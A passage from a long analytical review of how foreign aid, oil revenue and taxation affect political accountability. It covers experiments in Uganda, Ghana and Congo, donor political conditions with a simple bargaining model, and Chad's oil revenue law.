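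The political scientist Lucy Martin, who worked in Uganda, attributes the effect of paying tax to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain the same amount. Suppose, for example, that people feel a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. One worker earns 10 coins and pays 5 in tax, while another earns 5 and pays nothing, so both have 5 left. A leader then gives each of them 3 coins from public funds and keeps the rest. The untaxed worker is now 3 coins ahead, but the taxed worker is still 2 behind. Until the taxed worker has recovered all 5 coins, each coin the leader keeps matters twice as much to them as to the untaxed worker.

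*Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of Martin's game with volunteers in Accra, Ghana, and Kampala, Uganda. A "leader" splits 10 coins of public money with a "citizen", who can pay 1 coin to make the leader lose 4. The citizen says in advance which splits they would punish. Partners are anonymous and change every round, so punishing a leader cannot get the citizen a better deal later. The 10 coins were worth about $0.30 in Uganda and $1.27 in Ghana.

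In two versions of the game, the citizen earns 5 coins and the leader's 10 coins of public money come from aid or oil. In the tax version, the citizen earns 10 coins and pays 5 in tax, which the researchers double to make the leader's 10. Every citizen therefore has 5 coins when the leader divides the public money, and only the source of that money differs. Citizens in the tax version required about 10 per cent more from the leader to refrain from punishing. If citizens in the aid version were satisfied with 4 coins, for example, taxed citizens would require about 4.4.

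The most realistic test took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a 2016 campaign that collected property tax in neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. For most residents, this was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. Weigel measured political participation by whether people attended the government's town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of its performance. The share who did either rose from roughly 16 to 21 per cent.

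Weigel reports that taking part cost the average citizen about a day's household income, and that people in taxed neighbourhoods spent 43 per cent more on it than people elsewhere. This makes it less likely that residents were only being polite to researchers.

But so few people paid that payment alone probably did not cause the increase. If only those who paid had changed their behaviour, their participation would have had to rise by more than 40 percentage points (5 ÷ 0.115) to produce the overall effect. More likely, many people responded to being registered and asked for money. The campaign also led people to believe that the provincial government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater responsibility to provide public services. Some may have become more active because they now thought the government was worth approaching.

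It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation, notes that participation could fall again if people get used to tax collectors. The experiment also did not test whether Kananga's residents watch tax money more closely than aid money. It is evidence that a new tax can draw people into politics, but not that they neglect money from other sources.

### Experiments that only name the source

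Surveys in Uganda in 2014 and Ghana in 2015 compared these sources of money. Interviewers told people that the government would receive a large sum over the next few years (at least 5 trillion shillings in Uganda or 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana). They randomly varied whether they said it would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. A fourth group heard instead about aid that would go to a non-governmental organisation (NGO).

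The interviewers then invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or donate part of their interview payment to a watchdog group. About half signed and about half donated, whether the money came from taxes, oil or aid to the government. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) also found that the source of the money made no difference among people who paid income tax, people who distrusted the government, or opposition supporters.

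People did respond differently to aid for an NGO, mainly in Uganda. They expected it to do more good and were more willing to act to make sure it did. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues had predicted that people would be less willing to act, because they would see less need to monitor an NGO. People may be more willing to act when they think the money has some chance of reaching them.

More than 500 members of parliament in the two countries took part in a similar experiment. They did not expect tax money to benefit the public more than oil money or aid, according to the published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019). If taxpayers watch their money closely, politicians should have noticed and expected a difference. This result is harder to dismiss than the citizens' answers because legislators deal with budgets and voters as part of their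 job.

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues then tested whether people demand more accountability for aid than for oil. Earlier research suggested they might, since Ugandans thought donors' projects were less corrupt than the government's and more likely to benefit them. The team combined the two surveys with three rounds of the coin game and a new field experiment, making six experiments in all. They found no significant overall difference between aid and oil in any of them. The two surveys were also used to compare taxes with oil and aid, so the two studies are not independent.

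The 2018 field experiment addressed the complaint that one sentence in a survey is too weak to change anyone's behaviour. Interviewers told 836 Ugandans, most of them in towns, how much aid or oil money the government had received over ten years. They worked out what an equal share would have been for each village and household, and went through the figures twice, the second time on a board. People who heard about aid raised their estimates of its share of the budget. But they were no more likely than the oil group to write to a national politician, ask for the survey results or choose a good-governance group to receive a donation. They were more likely to sign up for budget news by text message, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Neither group behaved differently from people who had heard nothing about either source.

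De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues also used equivalence tests to check that they had not missed a difference. These tests start from the assumption that a meaningful difference exists, then check whether the data can rule it out. The data ruled out differences between aid and oil larger than 0.1 standard deviations in the surveys, 5 per cent in the coin games and 5 percentage points in the field experiment.

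So if aid and oil do have different political effects, as Bermeo argues, the reason is probably what donors and rulers do rather than what citizens demand. The experiments also give little support to the idea that outside income makes people passive. In Uganda, a newspaper campaign greatly reduced corruption in school grants funded mostly by aid, and Malawians have protested repeatedly over the theft of donor-funded medicine. Jablonski cites both cases in *Voting for Foreign Aid* (2024) and asks why people who lose a clinic or a classroom to theft should care whose money it was.

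### Do officials and legislators behave differently?

Outside income could also weaken accountability through government officials, who might see less reason to serve taxpayers if they know their salaries no longer depend on taxes. Sigman, Harris and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,641 central government employees in Ghana and 1,537 in Uganda (*Do Bureaucrats Contribute to the Resource Curse*).

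One group read that oil would bring the government at least $500 million in extra revenue over the next few years, while tax revenue would probably stay the same. A second group read about the extra money but not its source, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated three statements on a five-point scale: that overburdened officials may delay responding to taxpayers, that governments may spend more in districts that help elect them, and that an official may divert public money to pay for a sick relative's care.

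News of oil money made no clear difference to any of these answers in Uganda. In Ghana it affected only the statement about taxpayers, where the share of officials who strongly disagreed that they could keep taxpayers waiting fell from 74 to 69 per cent.

The effect came from officials with low salaries or no political connections. Sigman and colleagues had expected well-connected officials to respond most, since those officials had the best chance of sharing in the money. The researchers suggest that the low-paid or unconnected officials resented money they would never receive and lost interest in serving the public. Sigman and colleagues thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. However, the result for officials without connections holds after correcting for the many groups compared.

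The finding of no effect is weaker here than in the experiments on citizens. Sigman and colleagues treated any difference smaller than 0.36 standard deviations as unimportant, a threshold more than three times as large as the one in the citizen surveys. The experiment also concerned only oil. The effect of aid could be quite different, because an official in an aid-dependent ministry deals with donors who inspect the accounts.

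Legislators may not prefer aid to other money. In a survey experiment that Jablonski describes, Ugandan members of parliament were more supportive of a development project when they believed the government, rather than a donor, was funding it. The researchers attribute this to politicians' belief that they have less control over donors' projects, and so fewer chances for corruption and patronage. The result fits the argument that project aid gives a ruler less to hand out than cash does.

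### Why does paying a tax matter more than hearing about one?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why the experiments disagree. One is that people in Ghana and Uganda hardly notice the taxes they pay, because value-added tax is included in prices. This may explain part of the result. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado and colleagues (2024) found that people who knew little about their taxes were less likely to feel that tax revenue belonged to them.

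But hidden taxes can't fully explain this result. Income tax is much easier to notice, yet people who paid it did not demand more accountability for tax money either. The interviewers had also just told people that the money would come from taxes. And members of parliament, who presumably know about value-added tax, saw no difference between the sources.

Another explanation is that people feel they own all public money, whatever its source, which would explain why half of them acted to protect oil money and aid as well as taxes. Jablonski describes a later laboratory study by de la Cuesta and colleagues in which taxed citizens punished leaders more, but the gap disappeared once researchers reminded people that aid belonged to them too. In Peru, however, Alvarado and colleagues found it easier to change people's sense of ownership over taxes than over mining fees. A campaign telling citizens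 that aid is their money might therefore work in some places and not others. A reminder given just before a decision in a laboratory may also have much more effect than one heard months before an election.

The third explanation, that losing money motivates people more than hearing about a tax, fits the pattern of results best.

| Experiment | How people encountered the tax | Effect on their demands |
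|---|---|---|
| Paler, Indonesia | Simulated payment | 1 to 5 percentage points more political action |
| Coin games, Ghana and Uganda | Lost half their wage in the game | About 10 per cent higher |
| Weigel, Kananga | State asked for a real property tax | Participation up about 5 percentage points |
| Surveys, Ghana and Uganda | Heard that tax money was coming | No difference |

These experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The surveys may also have been too small to detect effects like Paler's. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues calculate that their combined surveys could reliably detect a difference between aid and oil as small as 0.085 standard deviations, or about 4 percentage points for an action that half of people take. The comparison with taxes came from the same surveys and probably had similar limits, so it could have missed an effect of 1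 or 2 points. The studies disagree about whether there is an effect, but none found a large one.

This suggests that the problem for aid-dependent states is the absence of taxes rather than the aid itself. Citizens seem willing to defend aid when someone gives them a petition to sign. But they may lack the prompt that a new tax provides, as it did in Kananga and, on a much larger scale, in the protests in Ghana in 1995 and Kenya in 2024. If so, aid weakens citizens' demands only to the extent that it replaces a tax they would have noticed, and the evidence that aid reduces taxes is weak.

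None of the laboratory or survey experiments can show how protest spreads, because each participant acts alone. Prichard's account of tax bargaining depends on taxpayers organising together. A 1-point difference in how many people sign a petition could disappear outside the experiment, or it could help a movement grow large enough that others join.

### Do incumbents win votes with aid?

Citizens can also hold rulers to account by voting them out, but aid could interfere with this if politicians get credit for what donors provide. Cesi Cruz and Christina Schneider found that mayors in the Philippines whose towns benefited from a World Bank project gained about 12 percentage points in vote share, even though they had no direct control over which towns received it. If voters reward politicians for things they didn't do, elections become a worse way to remove bad politicians.

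An experiment in Bangladesh suggests that voters credit local leaders for aid mainly when they don't know who allocated it. Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak studied a sanitation programme that assigned help to villages at random. Local leaders spent more time in the villages that received help, and where the leaders' role was unclear, residents gave them some of the credit. But when households won subsidies in a public lottery, the winners gave their leaders no more credit than the losers did.

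Politicians often try to keep their role in aid projects unclear. EU officials in Lusaka told Dreher, Pan and colleagues (2025, *The Electoral Effects of Foreign Aid*) about a road in Zambia financed by the EU and two development banks. The government put up a huge billboard of President Banda with the slogan "The government will do it", placed so that it hid the EU's sign. A senior official at Zambia's road agency told the researchers that ministers' sons often owned the local firms that won part of the work on another donor-funded road, and that these firms added a markup and passed the job on to Chinese contractors.

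Donors' own publicity does not always prevent this. In Bangladesh, another team found that telling people the United States had funded their local health clinic increased their confidence in local government. In Uganda, by contrast, Kate Baldwin and Matthew Winters found that people who learned that a donor had funded a Japanese aid project became less likely to say they would vote for the incumbent. This effect faded when the government did more to oversee the project. Most large experiments have found that knowing about aid has little or no effect on people's trust in government or willingness to pay tax.

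### What voters can learn from an aid project

Jablonski explains these mixed results with a model in which voters use aid to judge whether a politician works for their community. The size of the project matters less than what it reveals. The model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

new odds that the politician favours us = old odds × (chance of what we saw if the politician favours us ÷ chance of it if not)

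Suppose villagers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their councillor favours their village. If the councillor chooses where a donor builds schools, a favoured village might have an 80 per cent chance of getting one and any other village a 20 per cent chance. Because a favoured village is four times as likely to get a school, villagers who get one now think it 80 per cent likely that the councillor favours them, while those who don't think it only 20 per cent likely. If the donor chooses alone, both kinds of village have the same chance, so villagers learn nothing about the councillor from getting a school.

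Voters misjudge politicians when they are wrong about who allocates aid. If villagers believe the councillor decides but the donor really does, the councillor will get undeserved credit in some villages and undeserved blame in others. On this view, aid can help voters hold politicians to account, but only if voters understand how donors and politicians allocate it.

Jablonski and colleagues tested the model in Malawi, one of the world's most aid-dependent countries. They worked with a charity that asked 333 local councillors to recommend schools for help. A lottery then chose 83 of them, and for each one the charity gave a recommended school roofing sheets, solar lamps or teaching materials. The researchers surveyed 2,019 citizens before and after the delivery. They also texted people in randomly chosen communities to explain the roles of the councillor and the lottery.

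People whose school benefited became more likely to vote for their councillor and to believe that the councillor worked hard for them. Where a school missed out, the councillor lost votes, and people often blamed the councillor, particularly if they knew that councillors had been involved.

This also helps explain why earlier studies disagree. One study that Jablonski cites found that living near aid projects raised support for incumbents by 5 percentage points, while another, in three countries, found that it reduced support. Many earlier studies compare people who live near an aid project with people who live further away. If a project raises support by 5 points in one village and lowers it by 5 in the next, such a study will find a 10-point gain for the incumbent, even though the total vote hasn't changed.

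Malawi's voters were poorly informed to begin with. In the survey, 43 per cent could describe a project a donor had delivered to their school, but only 10 per cent could name anything their councillor had done for local schools. At 19 schools where councillors had built classrooms, 38 of the 126 people interviewed knew about the building work, and 13 of those credited a donor. Politicians there often failed to get credit they deserved, the reverse of the problem in the Philippines.

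Jablonski concludes that donors who bypass governments may do accountability more harm than good, and that budget support can be better for accountability because it shows voters whom their government favours. This is partly right, but it relies on voters knowing that the government controls the money, and Jablonski also says that donors' role in budget support is largely hidden from voters. In the model, a politician with full control sends all the aid to a majority of communities and none to the rest. Voters can tell exactly whom the politician favours, and the politician is usually re-elected. This is accountability only in a narrow sense, because the neglected communities know what happened but lack the votes to change it.

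### Votes and aid across Africa

Dreher and colleagues combined election results for about 700 regions in up to 45 African countries with data on aid from European donors and the United States between 1993 and 2020. They compared regions within the same country and election, and found that, on average, aid had no effect on the incumbent party's vote share.

They expected the average to hide a difference between well and badly governed countries. Where officials are corrupt and information is scarce, politicians can steer aid towards supporters and claim credit for it, while voters elsewhere may see a donor's project as a sign that their own government has failed. To test this, they let the effect of aid vary with a governance score from 0 to 100, on which higher is better. Their estimates imply roughly:

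change in vote share (percentage points) = (1.42 − 0.023 × governance score) × ln(new aid ÷ old aid)

If aid to a region doubles (ln(2) ≈ 0.69), the incumbent would gain about 0.35 percentage points in a country with a governance score of 40. The effect disappears at a score of about 62, and at 80 the incumbent would lose about 0.3 points.

These effects are much smaller than Dreher and colleagues suggest. They say that a 1 per cent increase in aid raises the incumbent's vote share by 1.4 points in the worst-governed countries. But they measure aid by its logarithm, so 1.4 points is the effect of nearly tripling aid. Even at the lowest possible governance score, doubling aid would add about 1 point.

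The evidence that aid makes incumbents lose votes in well-governed countries is also thin. When Dreher and colleagues split the countries in half by quality of governance, aid helped incumbents in the worse-governed half and had no significant effect in the better-governed half. The loss appears only at the very top of the governance scale, where there are few countries. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference.

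It is also uncertain whether aid caused the gains, because governments may send aid to regions that were already going to vote for them. To address this, Dreher and colleagues built an instrument from donors' total aid budgets and how regularly each region had received aid. For the worse-governed half, the resulting estimate is negative and far too imprecise to interpret. They prefer the simpler estimate, made without the instrument, because a test found no sign of bias in it, but the test could easily miss bias when the instrument is so imprecise. The difference between well and badly governed countries is more certain, since it was the same size with and without the instrument.

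Because the study compares regions with each other, it also has the problem Jablonski identified, which is that it can't separate votes won in regions that received aid from votes lost in regions that didn't. Nor can it detect an advantage that an incumbent gains in every region at once, for example by using budget support to pay civil servants on time before an election.

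## When donors attach political conditions

Citizens of an aid-dependent state may have little money to withhold from their government, but its donors can withhold a lot. A donor can set a requirement, such as a free election, check whether the government meets it, and give less aid if it doesn't. Taxpayers do much the same in a fiscal bargain, but they have to live under the government they are trying to discipline.

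In 1991, Kenya's government arrested roughly 300 people who had planned to attend a rally for multiparty democracy. Its main donors, meeting as the Consultative Group, suspended new aid until the government opened up the political system and tackled corruption. *Did aid promote democracy in Africa?* (Gibson, Hoffman and Jablonski, 2015) gives the sum as $350 million in one passage and as $250 million, more than a quarter of Kenya's development assistance, in another. President Daniel arap Moi lifted the ban on opposition parties in 1991 and held a multiparty election in 1992. Malawi's donors suspended everything except humanitarian aid in 1992, after the government killed more than 40 pro-democracy protesters. Two years later, Malawians voted out Hastings Banda, who had ruled since independence. Both governments also faced protests at home, so donors were not solely responsible for these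 changes.

### Adding conditions to the model

In the earlier worked example, a ruler with a tax potential of 100 and outside income of 60 conceded no accountability, because the money arrived regardless. Now suppose the donor pays a share, s, of its aid in proportion to accountability, a, and the rest unconditionally:

aid received = A(1 − s) + A × s × a

With T = 100, the ruler chooses a to maximise:

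money the ruler controls = (1 − 0.5a) × (40 + 50a + A(1 − s) + Asa)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice:

a = (30 − 0.5A(1 − s) + As) ÷ (50 + As), or 0 if that is negative.

With A = 60, the results are:

| Share of aid with conditions (s) | Accountability the ruler chooses (a) | Aid received | Tax collected | Money the ruler controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
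| 0.5 | 0.56 | 46.9 | 68.1 | 82.7 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 49.1 | 80.9 | 76.8 |

A ruler with no aid would choose 0.6, so fully conditional aid produces more accountability than no aid, because each concession brings in money from the donor as well as from taxpayers. But in this example, conditions have to cover more than five-ninths of the aid, about 56 per cent, before accountability is higher than it would be without aid. That threshold is the same however much aid there is.

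The result assumes that the donor observes accountability accurately and that the ruler believes the threat. Suppose instead the ruler thinks the donor will carry out the threat with probability p and will otherwise pay in full. A ruler who cares about the average outcome will then behave as if the conditional share were s × p. If all the aid is conditional and p is 0.5, the threat has the same effect as a certain threat to half the aid, so a is 0.56. If p is only 0.1, a falls to 0.16.

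### Did conditions open up African politics?

Donors' threats to cut aid became easier to believe when the Cold War ended. Until then, an African ruler who lost Western money could turn to the Soviet Union. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link aid to progress towards democracy. By 1994, 29 African countries had held 54 elections, in which voters removed eleven sitting presidents. By 1998 only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa had not held any kind of competitive election.

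In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), Dunning reanalysed earlier data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy only after the Cold War. This is consistent with conditions working once donors are willing to enforce them. But African politics also changed in those years because economic crisis had emptied many treasuries and Soviet support had ended. Gibson and colleagues also object that Dunning did not account for how democratic each country already was, which matters because democracies tend to stay democratic whatever aid they receive.

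The political scientists Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle found that explicit political conditions on loans were associated with less liberalisation in Africa between 1988 and 1992. Donors may have imposed the most conditions on the rulers most determined to resist, which would make the conditions look harmful even if they helped.

Gibson and colleagues studied how donors monitor governments through technical assistance, the experts and training that donors pay for. A foreign adviser in a finance ministry sees how officials spend money, which makes it harder for a ruler to divert aid to supporters. A ruler who can no longer afford enough patronage may have to offer opponents political rights instead. In the early 1990s, for instance, consultants on a World Bank project reported that Kenya's government had used the country's banks to make risky loans to politically connected firms.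 The World Bank cut much of a credit worth more than $100 million, and President Moi dismissed the central bank's governor, an ally who had used the post to provide campaign funds.

The study scored political concessions from 0 to 4 for each African country and year from 1985 to 1998. A ruler scored 0 for keeping strict limits on political organisation, 1 for announcing a change, 2 for formally allowing opposition parties, 3 for holding a multiparty presidential election, and 4 if that election was free and fair. An increase in technical assistance worth 10 per cent of GDP was associated with a score about 0.8 points higher. Total aid had no significant effect.

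Technical assistance was also associated with a smaller public wage bill, which they used as a measure of patronage. The wage bill was about 7 per cent of GDP at the lowest level of assistance and 1.5 per cent at the highest. But they had wage data for only about half of their sample, and a smaller wage bill can mean fewer nurses as well as fewer patronage jobs. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how technical assistance led to concessions. An increase worth 10 per cent of GDP is also enormous, since total aid exceeds that level only in very dependent countries.

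According to Gibson and colleagues, Joseph Wright argued in 2009 that aid promotes democratisation only when the incumbent runs little risk of losing office. Wright judged that risk by economic growth and the size of the ruler's winning coalition, and found that aid had a positive effect where the risk was low. A ruler who expects to win an election can hold one and keep both the presidency and the aid, while one who expects to lose would be handing the aid to a successor. The model above leaves out this risk because its ruler cares only about money, so it probably overstates what donors can get from an unpopular dictator by attaching conditions.

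### Evidence from beyond Africa

Political conditions can work only if donors favour governments that reform, although researchers who study aid and democracy usually treat donors' choice of whom to fund as a problem. In *Aid and democracy redux*, Kersting and Kilby (2014) therefore tested both whether donors reward democratisation with more aid and whether recipients respond to that incentive. They found both effects in yearly data on 156 countries from 1985 to 2011. Across 122 countries from 1972 to 2011, they also found that more aid was associated with larger gains in Freedom House ratings, and this link held in several tests for reverse causation.

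Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, used a source of variation in aid that is closer to random. The presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, rotates among those states every six months in an order fixed long in advance. The Council has most of its influence over the aid budget between July and December. Carnegie and Marinov reasoned that a country whose former colonial ruler holds the presidency in those months gets extra aid for reasons unrelated to its own politics.

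They used the presidencies from 1986 to 2005 and averaged each country's scores for democracy and human rights over four years. The extra aid improved both. Summarising an earlier version of the study in *Aid, democracy and rights*, Wood (2013) notes that the gains faded once the extra money stopped, faster for human rights than for democracy. Governments seem to have behaved better while the EU paid them more. But the extra money was not a reward for good behaviour, so the experiment tests the effect of more EU aid on its usual terms and provides little evidence about the effect of the terms themselves.

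The EU presidency's effect on aid may also have been less consistent than it looked. A preliminary reanalysis in Iannantuoni's *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021) confirmed that former colonies received roughly 16 per cent more EU aid on average after their former ruler held the presidency, but about 45 per cent of the 109 former colonies received less. Within single years, only the French presidencies of 1989 and 2000 clearly favoured the presiding country's former colonies over other countries, and even that difference disappeared after allowing for countries' other characteristics. The average also depends most heavily on seven countries: Libya, Somalia, Indonesia, Suriname, Rwanda, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The reanalysis reproduced the benefit for human rights on one index but not on another, and found no significant effect on democracy.

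### One donor or many?

A country with a single large donor depends on that donor's judgement about what democracy requires. Ziaja (2017), in *More donors, more democracy*, counted how many donors gave each of 133 countries more than $100,000 of democracy aid a year between 1994 and 2013. Each additional donor was associated with a V-Dem democracy score about 1 point higher, out of 100, in the next three-year period. Donors would have had to double the amount of democracy aid to get a similar improvement from money alone. The number of donors giving economic aid made no significant difference.

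Ziaja also built an instrument from the share of women in each donor's parliament and how regularly that donor had supported democracy in the recipient country. This raised the estimate to about 2.7 points per donor, which is hard to believe because it implies that Ghana's predicted score would fall from 90 to 58 if it had 11 democracy donors instead of 22. Ziaja defends the estimate by arguing that the instrument measures the effect only in countries where the number of donors responds to it. Even so, the simpler estimate of 1 point seems safer to rely on.

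Ziaja's explanation is that variety among donors gives local reformers a choice of backers. A women's organisation that one donor turns away may find support from another. Donors do differ a great deal. *Varieties of Democracy Aid Approaches* (Puginier, 2023) reports that in 2015 Sweden committed 30 per cent of its aid to democracy, most of it for human rights and participation by civil society. Japan committed less than 5 per cent, mainly to strengthen state institutions.

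Having many donors can, however, make conditions harder to enforce. In *Aid Fragmentation and Democratisation*, Ziaja expects that many donors giving general aid will struggle to coordinate and so have less leverage over political reform. Kenya's donors had leverage in 1991 because they acted together. If ten donors had each made a separate threat, Moi could have lost one donor's aid and still received the rest.

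On the other hand, a country with many donors loses less of its aid when one leaves for its own reasons. *Donor Fragmentation, Aid Shocks, and Violent Political Conflict*, which covers 106 recipients from 1970 to 2008, found that countries with more donors were less exposed to sudden aid cuts and less likely to suffer political destabilisation. Donors therefore face a trade-off, because having many donors protects a country from losing all its aid but also makes it harder to punish its ruler by cutting aid.

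### How conditions fail

Political conditions fail most obviously when the donor needs the government too much to punish it. Gibson and colleagues note that the United States attached few conditions to its economic aid to Pakistan and Egypt. Bermeo found that strategically important autocracies could still use aid to resist change after the Cold War.

Donors may also threaten to withhold aid for purposes other than better governance. The Center for Global Development warns that the European Union increasingly makes aid depend on access to raw materials and help in curbing migration, instead of on how governments treat their own people, and cites agreements with Egypt, Mauritania and Tunisia. ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, tried to explain the changes the EU made in a recent review of its aid to African countries. It found no significant link between those changes and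 a country's need or quality of governance. A government's votes at the United Nations on Ukraine and on human rights abuses were among the few factors that did predict them.

Rival lenders weaken a donor's political conditions even when the donor enforces them. In the model, a ruler offered 60 in fully conditional aid chooses accountability of 0.82. If a rival adds 60 with no political conditions, the ruler's best choice falls to 0.55. If the rival instead replaces whatever the first donor withholds, the ruler always receives 60 and concedes nothing. China's lending worries some Western donors for this reason, although it usually has purposes and conditions of its own.

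Finally, governments can satisfy donors with visible changes. Foreigners can tell whether an election took place much more easily than whether judges are independent or whether officials intimidated voters months earlier. Kenya's 1992 election met the demand for a multiparty vote, but violence and intimidation made it neither free nor fair. Gibson and colleagues expect rulers to start with the concession that gives up the least, perhaps a public discussion of multiparty politics, and then to delay or reverse the rest. Ziaja adds that conditions helped to spread democracy in name around the world without always changing how governments behaved.

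Some rulers refused even that much at first. Burkina Faso's government drove some opposition leaders into exile and executed others, and Cameroon's put dissidents on trial for subversion. Yet aid to both countries averaged more than 10 per cent of GDP over the 1990s, according to World Bank figures in Mkandawire (2010), *Aid, Accountability, and Democracy in Africa*. These averages do not show what donors did in any particular year, but neither government seems to have lost aid for long.

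### Accountable to whom?

The economist Thandika Mkandawire objected to conditions even when they work, because a government that must satisfy its donors to survive will listen to them more carefully than to its own citizens. The donors answer to voters at home, who mostly want to know that nobody has stolen their money. Mkandawire called the result the substitution of accounting for accountability.

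The usual theory of public services assumes that the people who use a service also pay for it and vote. If a clinic is bad, they can complain to someone who needs their money or support. When foreign aid funds the clinic, the taxpayers live in another country and never see it, and the patients can't vote in that country.

Mkandawire argued that new African democracies suffered most from this. During the 1980s and 1990s, donors made loans and grants conditional on privatisation, lower tariffs and tight budgets, a programme known as the Washington consensus. They also supported elections, but worried that elected governments would abandon the programme. An American aid official complained in 1997 that "agreements reached behind closed doors are now openly debated in parliaments". Donors encouraged governments to hand decisions to independent central banks and road authorities, which parliaments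 could not easily control. They sometimes drafted policy documents and then rewarded governments for "owning" them. Mkandawire called these countries "choiceless democracies" because voters could change the government but not its economic policies.

Donors can have more power over a democracy than over a dictatorship. If donors cut aid and clinics close, an elected president may lose the next election, while a dictator can stay in power. Donors who press hardest where they have the most leverage will therefore put the most pressure on governments that already answer to their people.

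Mkandawire was also sceptical of the civil society groups that donors support. Oil and mining have often produced strong trade unions, whereas aid has tended to favour organisations without members. Mkandawire called these "briefcase" organisations because they answer only to their foreign funders. Governments consult them mainly because donors require it. This is a serious problem for Ziaja's argument that a variety of donors helps a variety of local interests, since some of those interests might have few supporters apart from the donors.

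Defenders of conditions can reply that Mkandawire's examples mostly concern economic policy. A donor that dictates tariffs takes that decision away from voters, but insisting on a free election lets them make a choice they did not have before. The same distinction applies in the model, where conditions work because the donor rewards accountability to citizens. If the donor paid for obedience on economic policy instead, the ruler would obey, and citizens would gain nothing from the condition.

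This reply is convincing for a dictatorship, where donors have little accountability to displace. Banda, for example, was not answering to Malawians before the donors stepped in. The reply is weaker for an elected government, because the same donors usually make both kinds of demand, and a finance minister who depends on them for the next payment cannot easily accept one and refuse the other.

Donors tried to answer the criticism in the Paris Declaration of 2005, where they agreed that recipient countries should lead their own development policies. Many took this as a case for budget support. The idea was "mutual accountability", in which donors and governments would answer to each other as well as to their own people. Mkandawire doubted that this could work between such unequal partners, and suspected that donors felt able to give up some control partly because finance ministries and central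 banks already agreed with them.

Yet Mkandawire also saw signs that the problem was easing by 2010. Voters had begun to make demands that went against donors' advice, confidence in the Washington consensus had weakened, and better export prices and the rise of China and India had given African governments more freedom to set their own policies. A World Bank economist complained that democratic reform brought policy risks, including from election cycles. Rival sources of money could let an elected government follow its voters, but they could also let a dictator ignore both donors and citizens.

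### When the enforcer leaves

Democracy aid grew from less than 5 per cent of Western donors' aid projects in 1990 to more than 10 per cent of their aid in 2020, according to Puginier. The American cuts of 2025 then ended support for election monitors, independent newspapers and human rights groups in dozens of countries. That July, the State Department told its diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless the United States had a clear foreign policy interest in doing so.

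The withdrawal damaged every part of the arrangement. Local monitors and journalists had helped donors see whether governments were keeping their promises, so donors lost information as well as influence. American officials became less likely to object publicly to a stolen election. Because the cuts came from a change of policy in Washington, governments that had met their conditions lost money along with those that had not. That makes future promises of aid in return for reform harder to believe.

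People in the recipient countries had no say in any of this. If an American administration loses interest in checking Kenya's president, Kenyans cannot vote it out as they could their own parliament. In the model, accountability falls only from 0.82 to 0.6 when fully conditional aid of 60 disappears, because the ruler still has to bargain with taxpayers. That is probably too optimistic for the most dependent countries, since few governments responded to the cuts by raising taxes.

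Several other donors cut their aid at about the same time, which made them less able to take over, as Ziaja expects donors to do where there are many of them. Youngs, Viudes Egea and colleagues (2026) report in *European Democracy Support Annual Review 2025* that European governments' strategy in 2025 also put the protection of democratic norms within Europe first. Having many donors protects a recipient well when one of them leaves, but much less when they face similar pressures and leave together. The remaining donors may also support different people. Puginier groups the United States with Sweden and Britain as donors that favour civil society, while France, Germany and Japan tend to work through the state. A local watchdog that loses its American grant may therefore struggle to replace it if the remaining donors prefer to train the officials it monitors.

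## Budget rules, savings funds and payments to citizens

Donors usually cut off aid only after a ruler has misused some of it. Donors, parliaments and reformers have therefore tried to control the money earlier, by restricting what a government can buy with it, putting it in savings funds with limits on withdrawals, or paying it directly to citizens. Most of the well-documented attempts involve oil revenue, but with aid too, a ruler who wants the money has a reason to change the rules.

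### Chad's promise to spend its oil money on the poor

In the 1990s, a group of companies led by Exxon wanted to produce oil in southern Chad and pump it through Cameroon to the coast. The companies and their banks would build the pipeline only if a multilateral development agency joined as a partner. This gave the World Bank unusual influence over one of the world's poorest countries. The central part of the deal was a Petroleum Revenue Management Law, which Chad passed in 1999.

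Under this law, the companies paid Chad's royalties (a charge on the oil they produced) and its dividends from the project into a London bank account. The table shows how Chad had to divide each $100, based on percentages from the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009).

| Use | From $100 of royalties | From $100 of dividends |
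|---|---|---|
| Savings for future generations | $10 | $10 |
| Oil-producing region | $4.50 | $0 |
| "Priority sectors", such as health, education and transport | $72 | $76.50 |
| General government budget | $13.50 | $13.50 |

A committee of nine, four of them from civil society, had to approve spending on the priority sectors, but it could not punish the government for ignoring its decisions. Enforcement depended on the World Bank, which could suspend its loans and freeze the London account. The law did not cover the companies' income taxes, which Chad did not expect to receive until 2014 but which began to arrive in 2006.

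In 2000, Chad's government spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment, which broke no rule because the agreement did not cover the bonus. By late 2005, soldiers were defecting to a rebel coalition, and President Idriss Déby wanted more of the oil money for defence. That December, Chad abolished the savings fund, raised the general budget's share from 15 to 30 per cent and made security a priority sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*.

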